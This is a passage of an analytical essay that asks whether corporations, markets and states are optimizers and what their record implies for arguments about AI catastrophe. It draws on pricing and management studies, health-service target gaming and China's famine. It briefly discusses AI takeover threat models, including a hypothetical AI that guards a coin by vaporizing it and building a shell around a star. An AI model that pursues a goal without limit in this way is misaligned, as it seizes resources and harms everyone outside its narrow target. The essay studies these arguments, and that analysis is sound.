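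Companies count as optimizers on either account, but neither requires them to maximize anything. Economics textbooks usually assume that firms maximize profit, choosing whatever prices, products and methods bring in the most. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, thought nobody could do this, because people can find and compare only a few of their options. He proposed that they "satisfice" instead. They decide what would be good enough, look at options one by one, and take the first that meets the standard. They raise the standard if good options turn out to be plentiful, and lower it if not.

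A satisficing baker might try combinations at random until one earns a profit she considers acceptable. If 64 of the 1,024 combinations do, she is guaranteed at least 4 bits of optimization and needs about sixteen tries on average. To be sure of finding the best combination, she would have to try all 1,024. A satisficer is therefore still an optimizer, but a weaker one that saves a lot of effort.

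Milton Friedman gave the best-known defense of the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that competition drives out firms that pass up profits, so the survivors will behave as if they had maximized, however their managers think. If he was right, large and experienced firms in competitive industries shouldn't be passing up much profit.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, looked for such money in grocery prices. Their main data were checkout-scanner records from 2006 to 2014 for 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores belonging to 64 chains. Stores in the same chain charge almost the same prices, even though they often serve very different customers. In the average chain, income per person is about $23,000 at the 10th-percentile store and about $42,000 at the 90th-percentile one. Some stores have nine competitors within ten kilometers,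 and others have one or none.

How much prices should differ between stores depends on elasticity, the percentage by which sales of a product fall when its price rises by one percent. A store with elasticity e makes the most profit by charging e/(e − 1) times what one more unit costs it. Within a typical chain, e is around 2.22 at a store whose customers are fairly insensitive to price, which gives a multiplier of 1.82. At a store with more sensitive customers, e is around 2.81 and the multiplier is 1.55. The first store should therefore charge about 17 percent more for the same can of soup. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that the actual difference averages 0.4 percent. They estimate that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year by setting the best price in each store. That is 1.6 percent of revenue, which is a lot in an industry with thin margins.

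Shoppers may react differently to a weekly price change than to a permanent one. The researchers tested this using eight deals in which one chain sold stores to another, 114 stores in all. The stores promptly adopted their new owner's prices, so some products became permanently more expensive and others cheaper. Shoppers' long-run response was weaker than the weekly figures suggested, but it varied from store to store in much the same way.

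These takeovers also clearly illustrate Flint's point about changing a system's target. When the owner changes, the store immediately switches to the new chain's price list, even though the building and the shoppers stay the same. The new prices fit the neighborhood no better than the old ones did, so the store is reliably hitting a target other than maximum profit.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow asked managers and consultants why chains charge similar prices across their stores. The two most common explanations were managerial inertia and the fear that customers would be angry to find different prices in different branches. The researchers doubt that customer anger is the main reason, since few people know what a chain charges in both Akron and Milwaukee, and the more profitable prices would mostly mean discounts for poorer areas. They put more weight on inertia. Chains already plan elaborate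 sales, with timing and discounts that differ by product, but they have never applied that sophistication to differences between stores. A former executive described how managers respond to experts who suggest improvements: "if it doesn't solve my job I don't want your science". Chains with the most to gain do vary their prices somewhat more, as one would expect if changing the system took a fixed amount of trouble and attention.

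But the chains may be doing about as well as anyone could with what they know. *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin, 2019) estimated demand for 2,000 brands and concluded that shoppers at branches of the same chain in a local market respond to prices fairly similarly. The chains also can't easily tell the branches apart statistically from their own data. This seems a good explanation of why two branches in the same city charge the same prices. It works less well for branches far apart, where DellaVigna and Gentzkow think most of the gains from varying prices are, because they found that even a crude adjustment of every price in a store to local income would bring in a lot. Either way, the chains fall short of textbook optimization. Simon's theory allows for both reasons, that managers don't consider every option and that they can't always evaluate the ones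 they consider.

The second test was an experiment, and the firms in it missed much simpler opportunities. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free management consulting to a random selection of large textile firms around Mumbai. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from a network of researchers who run randomized trials, describes the 17 firms that took part. They averaged about 270 employees, which put them in the top one percent of Indian manufacturers by size. Their factories ran day and night, but the floors were often dirty, yarn and spare parts were frequently stored without a system, and almost a fifth of the workforce checked cloth for defects and mended it.

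Consultants spent a month assessing the plants of all 17 firms and recommending changes. They then stayed at 11 of the firms for another four months to help put 38 standard practices in place, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording defects by type and tying bonuses to performance. The other six firms were the comparison group. In the treated plants, defects fell by about half and output rose by 9.4 percent. Productivity rose by about 17 percent in the first year, and the researchers estimated that profit increased by roughly $325,000 per plant per year.

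With only 17 firms, the exact figures are uncertain. But the firms that got help were chosen at random, so the results are unlikely to reflect better firms choosing better practices. There is weaker evidence about why the owners hadn't already made these changes. They had apparently never heard of some of the practices and didn't believe the others would be profitable.

Bloom and colleagues' findings also bear on Friedman's defense. Competition had not forced the badly managed firms to close, seemingly because better firms couldn't expand quickly enough to take their customers. The better firms' owners had limited time to manage new plants. If this is common, a wide range of firms can survive competition, and we can't assume a firm maximizes profit just because it is still in business.

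Companies, then, do pursue profit, but they can miss large and fairly obvious gains for years. This supports, but only up to a point, one of Grace's suggested explanations for why corporations haven't destroyed the world, which is that they aren't coherent enough. The grocery chains and textile mills seem to have missed these gains mainly through inertia or ignorance. Some grocery managers did turn down better pricing when experts offered it, but the former executive said this was because it didn't fit their budgets and profit targets, not because it would hurt anyone. So neither study tells us much about whether a firm would pass up a profitable opportunity that hurt people.

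### What markets achieve

A market has no managers, so the case for calling it an optimizer depends on what economists can prove about its results. Their main theorem, the first welfare theorem, assumes that everything people care about has a market and a price, that no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, and that everyone knows what they are buying. It also assumes that people would always like a little more of something, and that what one person makes or consumes affects other people only through prices. If all this holds, and prices have settled at a level where supply equals demand for every good, no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient.

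The proof is short if we assume people only trade goods that already exist. Suppose a rearrangement of these goods helps Ann and hurts nobody. Ann's new basket must cost more than her old one at market prices, or she would have bought it. Nobody else's new basket can cost less than their old one, because a person who could get an equally good basket for less would have bought it and spent the savings on something extra. So the new baskets together cost more than the old ones. But both sets of baskets contain the same goods at the same prices, so they must cost the same, and the rearrangement is impossible.

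In Flint's terms, the market's target set is the set of efficient outcomes, which is large. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be efficient, because any transfer would leave that person worse off. Which efficient outcome a market reaches depends on who owned what at the start. The theorem also assumes that prices have already settled, and does not show that they will.

Hayek was more interested in how a market could get anywhere near such an outcome when nobody in it knows more than a tiny part of what is going on. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could set prices itself and run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could have that information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe the kind of information he meant, such as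 which trucks are traveling half empty this week, or which surplus stock could tide a town over an interruption in supplies. Much of this is hard to put into words, and it goes out of date before anyone can collect it. Prices let people respond to such information without having it themselves. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economize, without having to know which of the two happened.

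Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI may weaken this argument, and they use a small model to show how. A company has a headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafés, and the cafés could belong to headquarters or to the managers. Suppose a manager's efforts are worth λ times as much when headquarters directs both cafés together, and she could realize a share α of their value on her own. Then headquarters should own the cafés whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination would have to make her efforts more than 1.6 times as valuable. But suppose, as Hayek did, that a café is useless without knowledge of the neighborhood that only its manager can have. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning both, and the managers have more reason to invest in what they know if they own the cafés. AI changes this result by turning such knowledge into data that headquarters can store and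 analyze. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms and more concentrated industries. If they are right, organizations that somebody controls and can direct at a goal could gain the skill at using information that has so far belonged to whole markets.

The welfare theorem's last condition, that there are no externalities, is the one that fails most often. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Suppose a steel mill and its customer together gain $50 from another ton of steel, and the smoke from making it does $80 of damage to people downwind. The sale goes ahead, although everyone would be better off if the residents paid the mill and the customer $60 to cancel it. The proof fails at the step about Ann because nobody sells clean air, so cleaner air can make her better off without any change in her basket.

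Yudkowsky noticed that optimizing always means moving disorder out of the things you care about and into things you don't. He was thinking of waste heat, which bothers nobody. A market for steel similarly puts smoke into the air, but the smoke harms people who breathe it. A market can be extremely good at supplying goods that have a price while doing nothing to protect things that don't, and most stories about misaligned machines follow the same pattern.

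### Whether a market has one goal

We can measure a market's optimization in bits only if the market optimizes for a single ranking of outcomes. The welfare theorem doesn't provide one, because it doesn't rank one efficient outcome above another when they favor different people. The market would have such a ranking if it behaved like a single sensible trader.

Whether a market accepts a trade can depend on who owns the goods in it, as a simplified version of an example in Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* shows. Soares, an AI safety researcher, imagines a market with two traders, Alice, who cares more about peppers, and Bob, who cares more about mushrooms. Say that Alice wants to maximize p × p × m and Bob wants to maximize p × m × m, where p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms the trader has. The market contains 100 of each vegetable,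 and an outsider offers one pepper in exchange for one mushroom. If Alice owns practically everything, she accepts, because 101 × 101 × 99 is 1,009,899, which is more than the 1,000,000 she started with. If Bob owns practically everything, he refuses, because 101 × 99 × 99 is only 989,901. The total goods and the offer are the same in both cases, so no single ranking of the totals can predict both decisions.

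Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that even if every buyer and seller is perfectly consistent, very little of that consistency has to carry over to their total demand. Total demand will change smoothly as prices change. It will stay the same if all prices double, because the goods people own double in value too. And the value of what people want to buy will equal the value of what they want to sell. Beyond that, almost any pattern of total demand can come from some population of consistent people. This is because a change in price also makes some people richer and others poorer. If the people who own peppers also love them, a rise in the price can increase the demand for peppers.

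As a result, there may be several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and prices knocked away from one of these may wander instead of coming back. Economic theory therefore can't guarantee that a market passes Flint's test. Real markets often do recover from a bad harvest or a closed port, but we know this from watching them. The theorem concerns what some suitably chosen set of traders could do, and actual traders may not cause these problems.

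John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, once concluded that the world's financial markets don't have a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that they maximize. A good market is consistent in the limited sense that nobody can extract free money by trading with it in circles, but it behaves like a committee on which every member has a veto. He suggested that such committees might be a better model for capable systems in general than maximizers of a single utility function.

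Soares talked him out of it, and Wentworth's *Why Not Subagents?* explains why. John and David are sharing a pizza, and either can veto an offer to swap it for another. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

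They can do better by signing a contract before any offers come. John promises to allow a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David promises to allow one from anchovy to pepperoni. A lottery decides whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only difference is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which suits them both. They have a reason to keep signing contracts until no gains like this remain, and then the pair behaves as if it had a single ranking.

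Wentworth presents this as the intuitive core of an argument, not a finished proof. It assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely to come and how to share the gains. In the dialogue, Wentworth still maintains that even the best financial markets consist of people who coordinate poorly and pass up gains that ideal traders would take. Soares accepts this about many existing systems, but doesn't expect it to be true of AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future.

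The steel mill example suggests that Wentworth is right about present markets. Ideal traders would find a way to collect gains like the $60 that the residents ought to pay. This gain stays uncollected because thousands of people downwind can't easily sign a contract with the mill. The difficulty of arranging such deals is why markets pollute and part of why they lack a single goal. Traders who could arrange them easily might pollute less and act much more like one agent.

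### The dilemma

How much we can learn about AI from corporations and markets depends on what "optimizer" means. On Flint's definition, companies and many markets are optimizers, but so are trees and balls in valleys. The world is then full of optimizers, most of them harmless, so being an optimizer is not in itself a reason to expect an AI system to cause a catastrophe. An argument that it will must also say something about how strongly the system optimizes, what it aims at or how it gets there.

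Alternatively, "optimizer" could refer only to systems with Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimization, or only to those that pursue one consistent ranking and never pass up a gain. By the second definition, grocery chains that forgo $16 million a year aren't optimizers, and neither are markets that leave the residents' $60 uncollected. The fact that they haven't destroyed humanity is then no counterexample to the argument about AI. But the argument then needs more than the claim that people will build AI systems because they are useful, since grocery chains are useful too. It also needs evidence that AI systems will take the gains that grocery chains forgo. Soares thinks that sufficiently capable systems will, because they value the resources. Grace doubts that buyers will want such systems.

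People can easily confuse the two meanings without noticing. Someone might argue that companies will build optimizers because optimizers are useful, which is true in the broad sense, and then that optimizers try to seize everything, which is plausible only in the narrow sense. Critics of this argument can make the same mistake when they call corporations optimizers in the broad sense, observe that we have survived them, and conclude that we would also survive a single-minded maximizer.

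The number of bits of optimization a system achieves is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, so the danger of AI can't be explained just by saying that AI will optimize more. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads the next time someone flips it. About half of all outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can never score more than about one bit. Yet it vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell around a star to power its search of the universe for signs that the coin somehow survived. A grocery chain that picks one sensible price list out of trillions scores far more bits but does nothing comparably dangerous.

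The coin's guardian is dangerous because it never considers the job finished. One of Simon's satisficers with the same goal would have stopped when the coin was gone. Grocery chains stop well short of maximizing profit, apparently in large part because their managers have other things to do. People who expect catastrophe from AI need a reason to think that AI systems won't stop short too.

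## States and bureaucracies as the harder case

Grace tested the argument for AI catastrophe by applying it to corporations. The governments of the United States and China are far larger and stronger than any company, so some of her readers replied that corporations were the wrong test. They argued that if the worst risks from AI will come from the most capable systems, the worst risks from organizations should come from the most powerful ones, which are states.

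One reader illustrated this with an imaginary second Earth, where nobody has ever formed a group larger than a family. Its people expect larger organizations to make them richer, but some worry about a global catastrophe, so they ask us for advice. Telling them only about companies would be a mistake, because governments have stockpiled nuclear weapons and have sometimes gained enough power to bring disaster on millions of people.

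The reader matched these facts to the two routes to catastrophe in Grace's third premise. Nuclear arsenals resemble the quick route, though on a smaller scale, and dictatorships resemble the gradual one. No government has ever ruled everybody, and none seems to last forever, but the reader thought it possible, if not probable, that new technology would change both. Companies may also look safe partly because governments restrain them. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, and some companies might keep them if they could. The reader concluded only that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports or undermines the argument about AI.

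One objection is that states are supposed to protect their citizens, whereas companies are supposed to enrich their owners. Many states do have that purpose, at least on paper, but this makes their record more worrying, because they have done more harm than companies despite having a better official goal.

### Quotas, reports and planning

A bureaucracy optimizes by setting numerical targets and rewarding or punishing officials according to the results they report. Senior officials set the overall target, and the people below them divide it into smaller ones. In China in the 1950s, the central government set a grain target for each province, the provincial party secretary divided it among the prefectures, and each prefecture divided its share among the counties. The system works rather like a thermostat, except that a ministry gets its readings from people who may suffer if the figures miss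 the target.

Governments rely on crude targets partly because it is so hard to work out what everyone should do. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, considered whether the Soviet Union could have computed an ideal plan for its economy. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had invented a method for this kind of problem, now called linear programming. It finds the production plan with the highest total value, given a weight for each product and limits on labor and materials. If there are n quantities to choose and m limits, the best guarantee Shalizi knew of for the number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

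(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error that the planners will tolerate. When n and m grow together, the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing and each design of cloth separately. Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a planning problem with 12 million quantities in one second. But the plan also has to treat the same product in different places as different products, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only a thousand places, a single plan would take about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. A rougher plan would save very little time, because the computing time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error. Planners could split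 the problem into small pieces and have a separate computer solve each one independently. Each computer would then be much like a firm, and their plans would fail to match much as firms' plans do in a market.

Theorists have improved on that guarantee since 2012, so the thousand years is no longer a firm figure. Shalizi's other two obstacles don't depend on the speed of computers. One is that planners need to know what every factory can produce, and managers lie about it. The other is that somebody has to choose the weights, for example by deciding how many diapers are worth one towel. A company can compare products by the profit they bring in, but if a government sets all the prices, those profits only reflect its own earlier decisions. Citizens disagree about the weights, and a dictator can't have real preferences about billions of items. Junior officials end up setting most of the weights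 through bargaining and favoritism. So a planned economy, like a market, has no single ranking of outcomes to maximize.

### Hitting the target

Soviet managers learned to meet their targets without achieving what the targets were for. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes three ways this happened. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible manager exceeded the target only slightly. Factories performing above a common standard had a reason to slip back toward it. Managers also neglected whatever nobody measured, which usually included quality.

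Bevan and Hood then looked for the same behavior in the English National Health Service. From 2001 the government gave each hospital or ambulance organization a star rating, which summarized its performance on about 50 targets. Managers whose organizations did badly faced public embarrassment and could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved sharply. Since 1996, ambulances had been supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40 percent. Once the target counted heavily toward the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent within a year. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, hardly anyone in England had been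 waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 percent of patients on the list had been waiting that long.

Some of this improvement was false. If ambulance crews report honestly, a graph of response times should slope down gradually through the eight-minute limit. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit, and the graphs could show a spike at eight minutes followed by a sudden drop. Services also classed anywhere from under 10 percent to over 50 percent of emergency calls as life-threatening. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the door, because the four-hour clock started only when they came in. When the time patients could wait on trolleys for a bed was limited, some hospitals put the trolleys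 in hallways and called them beds. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had.

In the worst case, a major hospital met its eye clinic's target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

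Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody systematically checked the data. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations had gamed a target. They suspected that the government preferred not to look closely, since it wanted good figures as much as the managers did. A summary of Bevan's research from LSE, the London university where he worked, quotes a more favorable verdict from the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the approach worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". Both views can be right. False reporting alone does not easily explain the comparison with the other three countries, and a hospital can treat most people faster while harming a few whom the target leaves out.

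In Flint's terms, the health service was an optimizing system whose target was the reported figure. Patients' outcomes depended on how closely that figure reflected their treatment, and on how many doctors and managers cared about patients regardless of the figure.

### China's famine of 1959–61

In 1958 the Chinese government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize the country and collectivize its farming. By then the state controlled all production and distribution of food. Peasants could not own land, store their own grain or move elsewhere, and they ate in communal kitchens. Harvests fell in 1959, and deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, when local food reserves ran out.

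*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) estimates that the countryside had enough food to keep everyone alive. By its estimates, the average person needed 804 calories a day to survive and 1,871 for hard labor and healthy growth in children. After the government had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, about 2,329 calories a day remained for each person in rural areas. A famine on this scale was possible only if some places kept far less than others. The places with less were often the good farming regions. In normal years a province's death rate had little to do with how much grain it grew per person, but during the first two years of the famine the more productive provinces had more deaths.

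Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the government collected grain. It aimed to take everything a region grew beyond what its people needed for food and seed, so it took a larger share from productive regions. It also fixed each region's quota in advance and didn't lower it when the harvest fell short. Officials often needed more than a year to establish how large a harvest had been, so they projected the next one from harvests at least two years old.

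In a simplified version of their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. Harvests are normal in four years out of five and 20 percent smaller in the fifth. The government works out the average harvest and sets permanent quotas that would give each place about 134 tons in an average year.

| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
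| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Quota taken or supplied | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left after a poor harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Even the poor harvest comes to 336 tons, more than the 300 needed to feed everyone. People in the city notice no shortage, but Region A, which has the better land, is left with 94 tons and goes hungry. Its harvest fell by more tons than Region B's, and the quota didn't allow for that.

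To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues estimated how far each province's harvests between 1954 and 1964 fell short of what planners would have expected. Death rates generally rose with the size of the shortfall. Based on this relationship, they estimate that mortality would have stayed close to its level before the famine under a flexible rule that took less after a bad harvest. They attribute 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths to the inflexible rule, which leaves more than half to other causes, and they call the calculation crude.

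The government made the rule inflexible because it couldn't rely on local leaders' reports. They sometimes hid grain to feed their neighbors or enrich themselves, and at other times they exaggerated the harvest to please their superiors. If quotas had depended on their latest reports, they would have had even more reason to lie. Shalizi thought no mathematics could solve this problem. The Chinese government dealt with it by setting quotas without this information, so it couldn't tell when a village really had nothing left to give.

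Another campaign with a target helped cause the poor harvests. In 1958 the government set out to exterminate four pests, and it included sparrows because they ate grain. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao Zedong against this. Sparrows feed their young mostly on insects, and Zhu pointed out that an eighteenth-century Prussian king had tried to get rid of his sparrows, suffered plagues of pests and had to import more birds. Millions of people joined the campaign anyway, smashing nests and banging pots to keep the birds flying until they dropped. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

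Frank and colleagues compared counties with more and less suitable habitat for sparrows. Crop yields had been similar before the campaign, but afterward rice and wheat did worse where there had probably been more sparrows to kill. The researchers estimate that the campaign caused nearly two million deaths and about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields during the famine. Quotas rose in the counties that had lost the most sparrows, apparently because the government expected larger harvests there.

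Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* gives 36 million. The highest figure comes from the historian Frank Dikötter. Ó Gráda is skeptical of it in *Great Leap into Famine* (2011). Specialist demographers had estimated between 18 and 32.5 million deaths, and Dikötter took the top of that range and added roughly half again because local archives reported more deaths than published county histories. The total also depends on how many people would have died anyway. Dikötter assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand, which Ó Gráda considers implausibly low for such a poor country. James C. Scott, reviewing books on the famine in the London Review of Books, thought 45 million was about 10 million more than most experts would accept, but "not preposterous".

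Ó Gráda also gives reasons to be cautious about the claim that there was enough food. China may have been the poorest country in the world in the 1950s, and if officials inflated the harvest figures or counted grain with its husks on, the margin for error was much narrower. He finds that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and in those where the harvest fell furthest. The finding about harvests fits Meng and colleagues' account quite well, but the one about poverty is harder to reconcile with it, although a region can grow a lot of grain per person and still be poor. But if the margin was narrow, a rule that couldn't respond to a bad harvest was even more dangerous.

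### The submarine and the satellite

States with nuclear weapons have come closer to causing a global catastrophe than any company has. The United States and the Soviet Union professed opposite ideals, but each built an enormous arsenal to protect itself, much as instrumental convergence would predict. Two incidents are often cited as moments when nuclear war nearly began by mistake.

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. American officials had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but Soviet submariners later said it never reached them. B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and the heat inside was almost unbearable. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the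 captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might already have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

In the popular version, three officers had to agree before they could fire, and Arkhipov alone refused. But Orlov, whose recollections appeared in 2002, said that the captain, Savitsky, lost his temper and then regained it. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave the order at all, and accounts conflict about whether he could have fired without permission from Moscow. In his own account, given in 1997, Arkhipov placed the danger after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over the submarine, shining searchlights and firing close to it, and he thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack.

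The second incident began just after midnight on September 26, 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning center, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He said it was false. He thought it absurd that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. His superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in his log properly.

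People disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. He had no power to launch anything himself. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that no single source of data could have led either the Soviet Union or the United States even to consider a nuclear strike, because radar and intelligence reports would have had to confirm the warning. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, argued that by 1983 the whole Soviet system was set up to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly. Relations with the United States were extremely tense, and three weeks before the alarm Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board.

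The historical disputes matter because they affect which safeguards we think prevented war. If Arkhipov or Petrov personally prevented one, humanity was lucky in who was on duty, and refusal by people inside institutions may be the most important safeguard. If Moscow would have waited for radar confirmation, the state's own procedures were safer than the popular story suggests. Either way, the danger began with a mistake about what the other side was doing, and neither government was trying to start a war that day. It is also unclear how much can be inferred from surviving such episodes, since nobody would be left to study the worst ones.

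### Optimization, information and choice

Bad information is common to these cases but doesn't fully explain them, because leaders helped to create it. Before the famine, the Chinese government purged many of the officials who could have estimated the harvest. Mao also cut meetings of the party's top committee from twice a week to six a year. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine in July 1959, the leadership didn't reduce the quotas. Mao had also received Zhu Xi's warning about the sparrows before the campaign began.

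The World Peace Foundation traces the famine to one man's decision and calls Mao the biggest mass killer through starvation in history. Ó Gráda also holds Mao responsible for the policies, but doesn't think he knowingly starved millions. He thinks the leaders were slow to grasp what was happening. Mao was visibly shaken by reports from one devastated district in October 1960, and his deputy Liu Shaoqi understood the scale of the disaster only when he visited his home village the next year. Ó Gráda calls this "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance". That seems the better description of how the famine began. Ignorance is less of an excuse for how long the famine lasted, because the government went on feeding the cities first and remained a net exporter of grain until 1961.

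Events after the famine suggest that optimization mattered as well. The government kept the same basic system of fixed quotas, with all its delays, but cut its share of the grain harvest from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965. Output per person fell by 5 to 10 percent several times in later years without causing another famine. These falls were smaller than the 15 percent drop of 1959, and the government had also abandoned its most extreme farming policies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of taking less grain. Still, the famine came when the state tried to take the entire surplus based on a wrong figure, and it appears that a badly informed state could avoid famine as long as it left people a margin.

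China's famine weakens the suggestion that organizations are safe because they aren't smart or coherent enough. In 1959 the Chinese state could not count its own harvest, and tens of millions of people may have died as a result. Incompetence limits what an organization can achieve, but it does little to limit the harm when the organization controls everyone's food.

The famine is also poor evidence for the usual argument that an AI system becomes more dangerous as it gets better at pursuing its goals. China's planners wanted the farmers alive to grow the next harvest. With better information and the same goals, they would probably have taken less grain from starving villages. More ability would have helped because the state depended on the people it was harming, whereas the argument about AI concerns systems that might not depend on people.

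## How much more capable and how much faster a group can be than its members

The most common answer to Grace is that institutions aren't capable enough to destroy humanity. An organization that set out to overpower everyone on Earth would have to outthink the many people trying to stop it, which a government that already controls its people's food doesn't have to do. On this view the organization would fail, because its abilities stay tied to those of its members, while an AI system's need not. The strength of this answer depends on how far a group can outperform its members and how quickly it can act.

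### What corporations have and lack

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and, in the definition the EA Forum takes from the book, must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general fields.

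Today's companies can't meet that last definition, since a collective superintelligence would have to beat current systems, including them. Still, collective superintelligence is the form of superintelligence they come closest to, according to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because people can split these jobs into human-sized pieces. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

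Bostrom thought that each of the three forms could eventually produce the others, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on this part of the book. A collective that can't think quickly might still design a machine that can, and several large companies are now trying to design one.

According to Arbital, because corporations consist of people, they have general intelligence, can plan with the whole situation in view, and understand other people well enough to deceive them. They far outperform individuals at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing's best airliner, for example, is much better than anything one Boeing engineer could design alone. But if Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have found the best player on its staff but probably couldn't have made that person play much better, and it would have lost to the world champion.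 Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are often worse strategists than their own chief executives.

Corporations are also bad at improving their own intelligence. Most of it is in their employees' brains, which the company can't redesign, and attempts to reorganize everyone tend to add bureaucracy. Companies rarely do things that outsiders could never have thought of, unless their researchers know something nobody else does.

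The Go example slightly understates what companies can do. In 2016 a company beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by building a program called AlphaGo. Miles sets such cases aside by considering only corporations that don't use AI. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it applies to fewer and fewer real companies.

### Whether danger requires efficiency

One of Arbital's tests for superintelligence is efficiency. Its article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines this relative to an observer and within a field. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if you could tell that its guess would be 10 percent too high, it could have worked that out too and corrected it. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you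 can't think of a strategy that would achieve its goals better than the one it has chosen.

Short-term prices of heavily traded shares are close to epistemically efficient, meaning that although they are often wrong, hardly anyone can reliably say whether they are too high or too low. A good chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, who should assume there is a good reason for any move that looks like a mistake. Nobody has found a way to combine both kinds of efficiency in an institution. Even if you spent a hundred million dollars on a market in which people bet on the merits of different nuclear reactors, it wouldn't produce the best design.

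Companies are not efficient in either sense. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that investors had recognized as a mistake for years. Such mistakes last because investors have no way to profit from correcting them. The grocery chains and textile mills described earlier are not efficient either. Arbital concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

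A commenter on the page replied that this may be true but has little to do with why people make the comparison. In the commenter's view, few arguments about dangerous AI assume that the AI is better than people at everything. A system that was much better at some things and worse at others could be just as hard to control, and the problem stays the same in kind when people lose their last advantage. The commenter also thought that people reason better about AI when they imagine an "idealized corporation" than when they imagine an idealized human. A defender of the page answered that efficiency is a plausible result of enough cognitive power and a compact way to distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things, but conceded that people often assume efficiency when a much weaker assumption would support their conclusion.

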